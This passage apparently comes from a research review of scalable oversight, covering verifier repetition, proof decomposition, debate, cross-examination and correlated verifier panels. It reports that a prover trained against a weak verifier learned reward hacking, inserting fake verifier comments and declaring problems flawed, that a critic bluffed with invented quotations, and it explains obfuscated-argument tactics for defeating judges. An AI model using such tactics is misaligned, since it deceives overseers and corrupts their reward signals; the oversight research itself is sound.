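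The results also show that repeated checks are far from independent. GPT-5-mini accepted 92% of correct solutions in one check. If its mistakes were independent, only 38% of correct solutions would pass all twelve checks, and balanced F1 could not exceed 0.55. The measured F1 was 0.87, which is possible only if at least 77% passed. The model tends to reject the same correct solutions each time, so repeated checking loses fewer of them than independence would predict. It also tends to accept the same wrong solutions each time, so adding checks cannot reduce false acceptance below a certain level.

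### Breaking a proof into smaller claims

Reject-if-any also works on Hard2Verify, where the majority vote failed. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, ran GPT-5.4 mini eight times on each solution and flagged a step if any run had flagged it. This caught around 90% of the wrong steps. The voting experiment used a different verifier model, so the two results are not directly comparable. But Huang and colleagues saw the same contrast between the two rules on the same set of proofs, so the choice of rule is the most likely reason the results differ.

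Barkallah and colleagues mainly wanted to test a way to make each check easier. A language model first rewrites the proof as a set of short modules, each with premises, a conclusion and an argument in ordinary mathematical English. The verifier then checks each module separately, assuming that the earlier results the module uses are correct. A final step compares the reported errors with the original proof, discards minor objections and gives the verdict.

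In one olympiad solution, an early result showed that a set could not contain both a number d and its negative, −d. A later lemma wrongly treated this as meaning that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} is a counterexample, since it contains no number together with its negative but has numbers of both signs. The rewritten proof put the early result next to the lemma that misused it, and the verifier caught the mistake.

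On Hard2Verify, rewriting found about as many wrong steps as reading the original solutions eight times, but it wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per solution. More calls alone did not produce this benefit. When Barkallah and colleagues checked each original step in a separate call, with the whole solution as context, the verifier became less likely to report errors. It needed six rounds, or about 56 calls per solution, to find as many errors as it did when checking the whole solution in a single call.

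Research mathematics was much harder. One test used 100 papers with 109 errors that their authors later acknowledged. Even after eight runs, both the direct reading and the rewritten version missed roughly 40% of these errors, although a verifier only had to name the right lemma or theorem. Rewriting still found more errors and raised fewer false alarms than direct reading.

Another test used 16 AI-written proofs in which expert referees had found 24 errors. The verifier, GPT-5.5 at high effort, had to say where each error was and what was wrong. It found 54% of the errors in a single direct reading, and further readings added almost nothing. It found nearly the same errors each time, as one would expect if many errors were invisible to it. Rewriting the proof raised the share to 66% in one run and 71% with repeated checks. With only 24 errors in the sample, the increase from 66% to 71% amounts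 to about one error.

Whether a verifier can see an error thus depends partly on how it reads the proof. A better layout or longer reasoning can lower the floor on the rate of missed errors, whereas repeating the same reading only brings the rate closer to that floor. Rewriting the proof can also hide errors, because the model doing it may repair a flawed argument or leave it out. Barkallah and colleagues check each module against the original for this reason. Neither they nor Huang and colleagues trained a prover to exploit the method.

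### Averaging repeated scores

Verifiers that compare several attempts at a task can average their scores over repeated runs. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of tasks that an AI agent carries out through a computer's command line. Gemini 2.5 Flash read a successful and a failed attempt at the same task and scored both. For each attempt, they weighted every possible score by its probability instead of using only the most likely one. This eliminated ties.

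With one run, the successful attempt got the higher score in 74.7% of pairs, and averaging 16 runs raised this to 77.5%. The gains shrank as the number of runs grew. Kwok and colleagues explain that averaging K runs divides the random variation in the score by K but leaves any consistent bias unchanged.

In one pair of attempts, an agent had to speed up a database query without changing its output. In the successful attempt, the agent compared the new query's output with the original's on the real database, and in the failed attempt it never did. The verifier preferred the successful attempt in 77 of 100 runs, so averaging the runs would probably get this pair right. If it had preferred the failed attempt in most runs, averaging would probably have made the wrong choice more likely, just as a majority vote does.

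Asking different questions helped at least as much as repeating the same one. Kwok and colleagues scored each attempt separately on whether it met the task's requirements, whether its output had the expected form, and whether the logs showed any failures. Accuracy was between 75.2% and 76.4% with any one question and 78.3% with all three.

They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose among five attempts per task by GPT-5.5, a much stronger model. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 83.1% of single attempts, and a perfect selector would have reached 92.1%. Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the success rate to 86.5%, a little over a third of the possible improvement. This shows that a weak verifier can help a stronger prover that is trying to do the task. It is weak evidence about oversight, because the experiment measured only which attempt the verifier preferred and set no limit on how often it could approve a failure.

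Kwok and colleagues also used the scores as a reward in training, where a prover might learn to exploit them. But in both experiments the reward also included a signal of real success from the environment or the answer key, so neither tests what would happen if the verifier's score were the only reward.

### Longer reasoning against stronger provers

Most of these experiments give the verifier more computation without changing the prover's strength. An appendix by Zhou and colleagues varies both. Two of their models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, can answer with or without long reasoning. In the main experiment, they worked without it as both provers and verifiers. In the appendix, they used it to check solutions by all 15 provers.

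With long reasoning, the verifiers' detection rate still fell as the provers got stronger, but perhaps less steeply than in the main experiment. Zhou and colleagues plot detection rates as colours and give no figures for the difference. The colours go from red to blue, which marks low rates, in the main experiment, but only from red to white with long reasoning.

The slope of this decline determines how long the gain from longer reasoning lasts as provers improve, but the results in the appendix are too coarse to show how much the slope changed. The verifiers also had an advantage they would be unlikely to have against a real prover, since only they could reason at length.

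### When the prover gets more computation too

If an honest prover can also use more compute, both the prover and the verifier may benefit. Huang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write solutions to the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, check them and revise them. Without checking, it scored 13 of 42 points. It scored 17 with 12 checks per round and 22 with progressive verification, at eight to ten times the original number of tokens (the units of text a model processes). Two problems got no points under any method, and the score on another fell from 6 to 4. Each method was tested on only one set of solutions, so a difference of a few points could be due to chance.

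A prover can also use its extra computation to keep producing attempts until the verifier accepts one. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that as a model produces more attempts, the chance that at least one is correct keeps rising, but common ways of picking out a correct one, such as majority votes and reward models, do not keep up.

A formula from Iyengar gives the limit. Let p be the share of the prover's attempts at a problem that are correct, τ the share of correct attempts the verifier accepts, and f its false acceptance rate. If the prover submits one of the accepted attempts at random, then with enough attempts the chance that it is correct approaches:

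τp / (τp + f(1 − p))

If a prover answers a hard problem correctly on 10% of attempts, and the verifier accepts 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, only about 35% of accepted answers are correct. More attempts cannot raise that share, but lowering the false acceptance rate to 5% would raise it to 68%. The problem is easy to miss when there are few attempts. Iyengar shows that the success lost to false acceptances is at most the number of attempts times the false acceptance rate. With a rate of 0.1%, the loss over ten attempts is at most 1 percentage point, so the verifier looks almost perfect, but over 1,000 attempts the bound rises to 100 percentage points and no longer rules out any loss.

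An adversarial prover makes many wrong attempts and needs only one to pass. In the earlier example with eight independent checks, a wrong attempt passes about 0.4% of the time. The chance that at least one passes is 22% with 64 attempts and 98% with 1,024. Each extra check halves a single attempt's chance of passing, which offsets a doubling in the number of attempts. Ten more checks would therefore offset roughly a thousandfold increase in attempts, but with 18 checks the verifier would reject 60% of correct work.

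Extra checks don't help with errors the verifier cannot see. If 20% of wrong attempts contain such an error, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten wrong attempts gets through is at least 89%, however many checks the verifier makes. The 20% also depends on the prover. If a prover learned to make only invisible errors, the verifier would accept all its wrong work, and extra checks would only lead it to reject more correct work.

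Small tests may give no warning of such a failure. *ROC-N-Reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied verifiers that give scores, using best-of-n selection and rejection sampling, which draws attempts until one reaches a passing score. The paper proved that the accuracy of both methods on a given problem depends on the shape of the verifier's ROC curve. This curve shows the share of correct answers and the share of wrong answers that the verifier would accept at each possible passing score.

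Rejection sampling does better for the same amount of computation, but with unlimited computation the two methods reach the same accuracy. Dorner and colleagues also proved that one generally cannot predict this final accuracy from results with little computation. Experiments with Qwen and Llama models on two sets of mathematics problems supported both findings. More computation here means more attempts by the prover, so these results do not show how a verifier improves with longer reasoning.

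When a verifier picks the best of many attempts, the result depends on its very highest scores, which a small test rarely reaches. Suppose two verifiers are identical except that one scores 1% of wrong answers above every correct answer. If the prover is right half the time, 0.5% of its attempts will be wrong answers of this kind. With best-of-4, there is about a 2% chance that the candidates include one, so the two verifiers look almost equally good. With best-of-1,000, the chance rises above 99%, and the flawed verifier nearly always picks a wrong answer.

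## Does questioning the prover expose errors the verifier would miss?

By questioning the prover, a verifier can sometimes expose a false claim even when it could not see the error itself, however much it checked. It does this by asking something that only a prover with a true claim could answer reliably, and this works even if the prover has unlimited computing power.

### A test that computing power cannot beat

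A standard example in complexity theory involves graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six points and six lines, but they are not isomorphic, because the hexagon is in one piece and the triangles are in two. In large graphs the difference can be much harder to find. Suppose a prover claims that two such graphs are not isomorphic, and the verifier cannot tell by looking. The verifier can test the claim as follows:

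1. It secretly flips a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. It shuffles the labels of that graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. It asks which graph the shuffled copy came from and compares the reply with the coin.

If the claim is true, the copy matches only one of the originals, so a sufficiently powerful prover always answers correctly. If the claim is false, a shuffled copy of one graph looks exactly like a shuffled copy of the other, so even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess the coin flip. The chance of guessing right in all k rounds is 2⁻ᵏ, which is below 0.1% after 10 rounds and about one in a million after 20.

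Extra rounds of questioning add no false rejections, unlike repeated checks of a written proof, because an honest prover passes every round. For this task, the verifier can tolerate any ratio of prover capability to its own.

The test works only if the verifier keeps its coin flip private, since a prover that saw the result would always pass. The claim must also be precise enough that a prover defending a false one can do no better than guess. Finally, the verifier must be able to recognise the right reply, which is easy here because it chose the answer before asking.

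Most questions in ordinary language lack these features. If a prover says that a merger is unlikely to break competition law, the verifier has no obvious way to disguise the case so that only a prover with a sound opinion could pass. The verifier can ask for more detail, but it may be unable to tell a good reply from a bad one. Zhang and colleagues therefore do not count requests for clarification as evidence, although these requests can guide later checks.

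### Why it helps to question separate copies

A single prover can tailor each answer to the question. Suppose it falsely claims that a map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. If the verifier picks a border and asks for the colours of the two countries, the prover can pass by naming any two different colours.

Two copies of the prover that cannot communicate have a harder time defending a false claim that a map can be coloured with the allowed colours so that no neighbours match. The verifier picks a border at random, asks one copy for the colours of both countries, and asks the other for the colour of one of them, chosen at random. The second copy's possible replies form a complete colouring of the map, and because the claim is false, every colouring has at least one border where the neighbours match. If the verifier picks that border, the first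 copy must either give a matching pair or contradict the second copy about at least one country. On a map with B borders, the verifier therefore catches the false claim with probability at least 1/(2B) per round. With 100 borders, the claim survives 1,000 rounds less than 0.7% of the time. Copies that agreed on a valid colouring beforehand always pass.

On a small map, the verifier could ask for the whole colouring, but separation matters when the full answer is too long to write out. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano) applies the idea to debates between two AI systems. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of the debater, which the opponent can question later. The copy has no information about which part of the argument the debate has moved on to, so it cannot pick whichever meaning of a vague statement has become convenient. In theory, this extends the problems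 that an efficient judge can settle from PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory, to NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power.

Language models are easy to separate, since a model in a new conversation has no access to the old one. But the method only exposes inconsistency. A false claim about a colouring must lead to a contradiction somewhere, whereas a model that is wrong about a date or a legal rule can give the same wrong answer in every conversation.

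### Follow-up questions

Early work with language models relied on this kind of inconsistency. In *LM vs LM* (2023), one model cross-examined another over several turns and looked for contradictions, which substantially improved the detection of factual errors. The verifier in *Trust but Verify* can accept an answer, reject it or challenge it. A stricter version challenges by default and targets the weakest part of the reasoning. A challenge helps only if the verifier can judge the reply, which may be why the verdicts in *Trust but Verify* were near chance on the hardest expert questions.

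People have a similar problem. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues had 192 people question a GPT-3.5 model about law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. Each person got four questions, each with two possible answers, and the model's own answer was right on three. The instructions suggested ways to cross-examine the model, such as asking about each option in a separate conversation. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's answer.

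Questioning exposed some errors. In 72 conversations, the participant chose the right answer even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, the participant drew out contradictions, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. In another 20, the model switched to the right answer. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a competent deceiver or a model whose false beliefs are consistent.

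An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues was more encouraging, because people who talked to a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that on factual questions, participants who continued the conversation past one turn were less likely to be right. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations. But the pattern also fits a strategy in which participants gave their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's answer when they didn't. That strategy can outperform both the person and the model working alone without any skill at questioning, and its advantage shrinks as models learn more of what people know.

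### Confidence in wrong answers

In Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, people had more time and better sources. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read an answer by GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. The answers were right 75% of the time. Half the participants also received the model's suggestions of what to look up. They scored 73%, compared with 74% for the others.

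After the research, participants in both groups were more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, so someone who confirms a few may come to trust the whole answer. The effect persisted when participants earned an extra $15 for each correct answer.

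The extra help may have made no difference because the suggestions were poor. Experts thought that only about 40% of them would steer a non-expert in a useful direction. Ten people who worked without any AI also averaged 73%, and two of them outscored all 106 participants in the main experiment. This is weak evidence that seeing the model's answer did harm, because the group was so small.

Showing people both sides may reduce the bias. In the first experiment, half of the participants read model-written arguments for both answers before asking questions. Their overall accuracy was not significantly better, but they were right more often when the model was wrong, which is when false acceptance can occur.

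### What a critic adds

A critic can look for errors on the verifier's behalf. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning with coloured grids. The verifier had to label each of the prover's answers as correct or incorrect. In one condition, it read only the prover's defence of its answer. In the other, it also read a critic's response, which stated whether the critic agreed and why, and then a second speech from both the prover and the critic. The critic ran on the same model as the prover, and neither had to defend a position it judged false.

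Elasky and colleagues scored the labels using macro-F1, which averages the scores for identifying correct answers and for identifying wrong ones. They also reviewed samples of the verifiers' correct verdicts to see how often the verifier had worked through the problem itself.

| Prover and critic | Verifier | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic (points) | Verifier did its own checking, without → with critic |
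|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The critic made a large difference in the first three pairings and no significant difference in the other two. Where it helped, the false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points and the false rejection rate hardly changed, so the verifier became more accurate, not just stricter. The size of the gain is less certain, since using a simpler verifier prompt reduced it from 14 points to 7.3 for the largest Qwen pairing.

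Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the three pairings that improved, removing the later speeches left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged. In a preliminary test, letting the verifier ask questions between rounds also made no significant difference.

A single objection from a critic can help a verifier catch an error it missed. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes a programming task that asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The prover's program rejected a request only if s was less than n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. On its own, the verifier tried the sample inputs and an easy special case, then accepted the program. The critic pointed out the correct minimum and gave an example that the program would get wrong. The verifier then worked through a test it had not thought of, with n = 3 and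 s = 3, where the total must be at least 5, and rejected the program.

A correct objection doesn't help if the verifier doesn't check it. In another task, the critic told the verifier, gpt-oss-20B, that a program failed when n was 0. The verifier drew up a table of checks that included a special rule for 0 that the program didn't have, and dismissed the objection.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that the critic must be better than the verifier at recognising wrong answers, and that the verifier must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Both conditions held in the three pairings that improved and failed in the other two, so the experiment cannot show how much each one matters. The result still justifies testing both on a small labelled sample before relying on a critic.

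In the successful pairings, the verifier's macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's, so the verifier had in effect adopted the judgement of a stronger model. That is useful if the critic is honest, but nobody had trained these provers or critics to mislead. The experiment shows better accuracy against existing provers, but it doesn't show that the verifier can resist adaptive ones.

### Two models on opposite sides

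A critic that is free to agree may overlook an error or have no reason to report it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two agents to compete. The agents take turns making short statements, and a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One agent's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

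A debate can also reduce a large question to a small one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a long software change. The critic says that one function returns a wrong value, the author traces the calculation, and the dispute narrows to a single library call. The human then only has to look up which version of the library is in use.

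The measured gains from debate have depended on what it was compared with. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found that debate beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the verifier questions it. But the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, which made consultancy easy to beat. Debate was not clearly better than having the verifier answer the question alone. When the prover could choose which answer to defend, debate was less likely than consultancy to reward wrong answers.

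Conflict between provers may confuse a weak verifier. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 work through their disagreement step by step instead of debating it. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest verifier's results by 6.3% on average but worsened those of two stronger verifiers by 3.7% and 2.8%. The paper suggests that weak verifiers find it easier to check a consensus reached in steps, while stronger ones learn from the argument. Cooperation also removes the incentive to expose a shared error, so its advantage might disappear if the provers learned to agree on a false answer.

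### An error that nobody can locate

Debate depends on a capable opponent being able to find the flaw in a false argument, but Barnes and Christiano found that opponents often can't. In debates they ran between people on physics questions, a dishonest debater could build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, but neither could find the mistake. They call this an obfuscated argument.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from the same contest as RSA-260. Suppose neither debater knows its factors. A quick test shows that the number is not prime but does not reveal a factor. The dishonest debater still argues that the number is prime, because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one could find the factors by repeating the question. The dishonest debater can keep dividing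 the ranges into smaller ones, and almost every range the judge checks will contain no factor.

A judge could probably see through this example, since the test for primes has a much simpler proof. The dishonest physics arguments were harder to tell apart from honest ones. To build a dishonest argument, a debater repeatedly picks a claim that sounds relevant and has about an even chance of being true if the debater's answer is wrong. After many steps, the debater has either reached a true claim or collected enough false ones to support the wrong answer.

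Spot checks do not help much, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and fails if any one of them is wrong, and a judge thinks it equally likely that the argument has no errors or exactly one. The judge checks 100 steps at random and finds no errors. An argument with one error would pass this check 90% of the time, so the judge's confidence that the argument is correct rises only from 50% to about 53%.

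A judge could check every step of an argument if it were written out in full, but the full argument may be far too long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that even when a model's own calculation is short, a version a person could follow may be too long for the model to produce. More capable provers may make this worse, because they can use concepts that take many steps to explain to a person.

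### Making the prover find the mistake

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by changing who has to find the error. In prover-estimator debate, the prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and an opponent called the estimator gives a probability that each is true. The prover then picks one claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate repeats these steps on that claim until it reaches a question that a person can answer. The prover earns a reward for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's error, and larger errors earn larger rewards.

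Suppose a dishonest prover divides the possible factors of RSA-2048 into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The estimator knows that at least one claim is false, but not which. If it has no reason to favour any range, it can give each claim a 90% chance of being true and still hold that the number is not prime. The prover cannot find the factor either, so it will usually pick a range without one, where the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points. Dividing that range into ten reduces the error to about 1 point, so the prover gains little.

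This makes the task harder for an honest prover, since the estimator can defeat a correct argument by expressing a little doubt about every part of it. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires stability. A step in an argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each supporting claim is wrong with probability at most ε. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the statement that most studies do so has ρ = 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be overturned to remove the majority. A conclusion that needs all ten of its supporting claims has ρ = 10, because a single error placed at random has only a 10% chance of affecting any given claim but always makes the conclusion fail.

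An honest prover's expected reward is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the depth of the decomposition. At a depth of three, this is 1/256 for ρ = 4 and 1/10,000 for ρ = 10. The protocol therefore suits conclusions that rest on many overlapping pieces of evidence better than long mathematical proofs, in which every line matters.

Soundness does not require stability, because the estimator can still win on average when a false argument is unstable. But the protocol rejects a true argument that has only unstable decompositions, so the method is safe but sometimes useless. An earlier version defined stability incorrectly, which undermined the main theorem, and the July 2026 version corrects the definition.

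The human in this protocol can be much weaker than the prover, but the estimator needs more computing power than the prover. The bound on the extra power grows exponentially with the number of claims in each step, and with ten claims it includes a factor of about a billion. The theorem also shows only that a suitable estimator exists for each prover. The proof uses the true answers to construct it, so training would have to find the estimator some other way.

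### When the prover trains against the verifier

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate with an adaptive prover in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition-style mathematics problems. A fixed smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, provided the reward by judging whether each answer was correct. They used the answer key only to measure the results.

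Without a critic, the prover soon learned to exploit the verifier. It declared problems flawed, used authoritative language and inserted fake comments from the verifier or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, these fake comments appeared in about 90% of solutions. The prover's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

Kenton and colleagues then trained the same model to act as a critic as well, rewarding it for persuading the verifier that the solution was wrong. With the critic, the verifier's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The prover's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the answer key supplied the reward. Accuracy also stayed close to its peak, which matters more than the higher peak because developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

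The critic also learned to exploit the verifier's preference for long replies. In early experiments, the critic's messages kept getting longer and it won almost every debate, so Kenton and colleagues had to limit its messages to between 50 and 150 words. They discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the prover became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

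Rebuttals made no difference in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, but Kenton and colleagues found that they helped when the verifier was very weak. When Kenton and colleagues turned off the verifier's reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words, the critic began to bluff, for instance by inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the prover reply kept the verifier more reliable, and the prover became almost as accurate as it had with the normal verifier and a single critique. Rebuttals did not help with the normal verifier. The two groups' results may differ because Elasky and colleagues' critics were not trained to win, so they raised fewer false objections to rebut.

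### Does the benefit last as provers improve?

None of these experiments trained provers of several sizes against the same verifier, with and without questioning, so none directly measures how long the benefit lasts as provers get stronger. Kenton and colleagues come closest. Their verifier scored 67% when solving the problems itself, and debate kept working as the prover improved from slightly below that score to about 75%. That is a modest lead, and both models came from the same family.

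Results without training suggest that a second side matters more as provers improve. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* found some evidence that verifiers became more accurate as debaters became more capable. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues in which stronger consultants, arguing without an opponent, persuaded verifiers more often and made them less accurate. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the most capable prover-verifier pairs gained the most from a critic, but their verifiers were also stronger, so the difference cannot be attributed to the provers' ability alone.

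The flat curve that Engels and colleagues found for debaters also suggests that debate might stay reliable as debaters get stronger. But they used the same questions for every model, and Recchia and colleagues point out that stronger judges may have done better simply because they knew more of the answers. People will mostly want to use stronger provers on harder questions, where the judge is less likely to know the answer.

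## Do several different verifiers catch what one misses?

A judge who knows too little to settle a debate might do better on a panel whose other members know different things. Repeating a check with the same verifier won't catch an error it cannot detect, but a different verifier may catch it. A panel helps less when its members make the same mistakes, as language models often do.

### The case for a panel

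In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed that a majority vote can be much more reliable than the individual voters. If each of nine voters is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 90% of the time. With more voters, that figure approaches 100%.

As with repeated runs of one verifier, a majority vote makes matters worse if the voters are wrong more often than right. Condorcet's argument also requires the voters' mistakes to be independent, meaning that, given the correct answer, one voter being wrong doesn't change the probability that the others are wrong.

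The effective number of verifiers measures how far a panel falls short of independence. For each item, write 1 if a verifier is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let r be the average correlation between two verifiers' records. If each record has variance σ², the average of k records has variance:

σ² × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

For n independent verifiers, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives:

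effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

A panel of ten verifiers is equivalent to ten independent verifiers if their correlation, r, is 0, and to one verifier if r is 1. As the panel grows, the effective number of verifiers approaches 1/r, so a panel with a correlation of 0.25 is never equivalent to more than four independent verifiers.

### Nine models worth two

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The models judged whether one sentence implied a second, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 sentence pairs had labels from 100 people, and the most common label served as ground truth.

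The mean error correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent ones. Adding more similar models could not raise this number above 1/0.391, or just under 2.6. Five models already gave 1.96 on average.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model, Qwen3-32B, on 71.8%. Kohli simulated a panel whose members had the same error rates on easy, medium and hard items but voted independently. That panel would have been right about 94% of the time. If each item counts as a game in the Elo formula used earlier, the real panel added about 2 points to the best model's skill, while independent votes would have added about 316.

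Even when all nine models agreed, as they did on 319 items, 9.1% of their verdicts were wrong. If their errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

Better ways of combining the votes hardly helped. A method that estimates each model's error rates from the pattern of agreement was right on 70.7% of items. Weighting the votes by accuracy, which Kohli measured with the answer key, was right on 72.2%. On this and three other datasets, the methods that gave stable results closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. On the other three datasets, the best single model beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points.

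Comparing the panel with the best model is harsh, because an overseer needs an answer key to know which model is best. The nine models averaged 67.5%, so the panel was a better choice than a member picked at random. People disagreed about many of the items, which leaves the labels open to dispute, but this ambiguity explains little of the shortfall. The effective number was only 2.67 even on the 179 items where at least 80 of the 100 people chose the same label.

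### Strong verifiers and independent ones

Panels of weaker models can be more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, built a panel of ten verifiers from five small open models, each with two prompts. Each verifier picked the better response in 1,133 pairs. The mean correlation between their errors was 0.21, which made the ten worth about 3.5 independent verifiers.

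A panel needs members that are usually right as well as independent. Three much stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were each right 91–93% of the time on a subset of 400 pairs. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their effective number, meaning how many independent models they were worth, was only 1.41. Their majority vote was right on 93.3% of pairs. A mixed panel of six strong models and five small ones had an effective number of 3.83 but was right on only 91.5%. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the mixed panel did better than the three strong models, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

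The correlations show what a second verifier contributes. If two verifiers have error rates e₁ and e₂, the chance that both are wrong about the same pair is:

e₁e₂ + r√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

If an overseer accepts a verdict only when two verifiers agree, two strong models with error rates of 8% each and a correlation of 0.56 would agree on the wrong response in about 4.8% of cases and disagree in 6.5%, leaving those cases undecided. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between strong models and small ones. Pairing a strong model with a small one that is wrong 34% of the time would catch more of the strong model's mistakes, lowering the share of agreed mistakes to about 3.6%, but would leave 35% of cases undecided.

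A high effective number can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues reversed some labels so that a group of verifiers with a shared bias produced wrong majorities. With 20% of the labels reversed, the effective number implied by the votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0, but only 79% of the verdicts with the broadest support were right. The effective number rose because a group that errs together disagrees with the other verifiers, which lowers the average correlation.

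### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, gained much more from combining verifiers. Their system, Weaver, picks one of a model's 100 answers to the same question. It uses 33 verifiers, which are reward models and prompted language models with up to 72 billion parameters. The verifiers' success rates at picking a right answer differed by up to 37.5 percentage points.

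A plain average gives a poor verifier as much influence as a good one, but estimating accuracy normally takes a large set of graded answers. Weaver needs grades for only about 1% of the questions, or five to ten of them. It uses these to estimate π, the share of the prover's answers that are correct, and then proceeds as follows:

1. It converts every score into a vote to accept or reject, and drops verifiers that seem uninformative.
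2. It counts how often each pair of verifiers votes the same way.
3. It finds the accuracies that best explain these counts, assuming that the verifiers err independently.
4. It calculates the probability that each answer is correct and picks the answer with the highest.

The third step works because accurate verifiers agree with each other more than inaccurate ones do. Let aᵢ be the share of correct answers that verifier i accepts and bᵢ its false acceptance rate. If errors are independent, the covariance between the votes of verifiers i and j is:

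cᵢⱼ = π(1 − π)(aᵢ − bᵢ)(aⱼ − bⱼ)

Three verifiers give three such equations with three unknown differences. Suppose half the answers are correct and the covariances are c₁₂ = 0.06, c₁₃ = 0.03 and c₂₃ = 0.02. If the verifiers do better than chance, a − b must be √(0.06 × 0.03 / (0.02 × 0.25)) = 0.6 for the first verifier and, similarly, 0.4 for the second and 0.2 for the third. Each verifier's overall acceptance rate then gives a and b separately. Weaver solves equivalent equations for all its verifiers at once.

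These estimates determine how much each vote counts. An acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by a/b, and a rejection multiplies them by (1 − a)/(1 − b). A verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones triples the odds when it accepts and divides them by seven when it rejects. If it accepts 60% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, its vote changes the odds only slightly.

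On four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions, Weaver picked a correct answer from Llama 3.3 70B's responses for 87.7% of questions on average. A perfect selector would have reached 91.9%. A plain average of ten highly ranked reward models reached 69.1%, hardly better than taking the model's first answer (68.4%).

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also tested a small version, with answers from Llama 3.1 8B and verifiers of at most 8 billion parameters. It scored 70.0%. Majority voting, which takes the prover's most common answer without using a verifier, scored 57.2% with the 8B model and 71.6% with the 70B model, which is almost nine times as large. But the small verifiers never checked the 70B model's answers, so the result provides little evidence about whether small verifiers can oversee a larger prover.

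Weaver also relies on the independence that Kohli found missing. In the example with three verifiers, suppose the first two share a blind spot that raises c₁₂ from 0.06 to 0.09. The estimates of a − b then change from 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 to about 0.73, 0.49 and 0.16. The method overrates the first two verifiers and underrates the third because it treats agreement on shared mistakes as evidence of accuracy.

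### Choosing an answer and judging one

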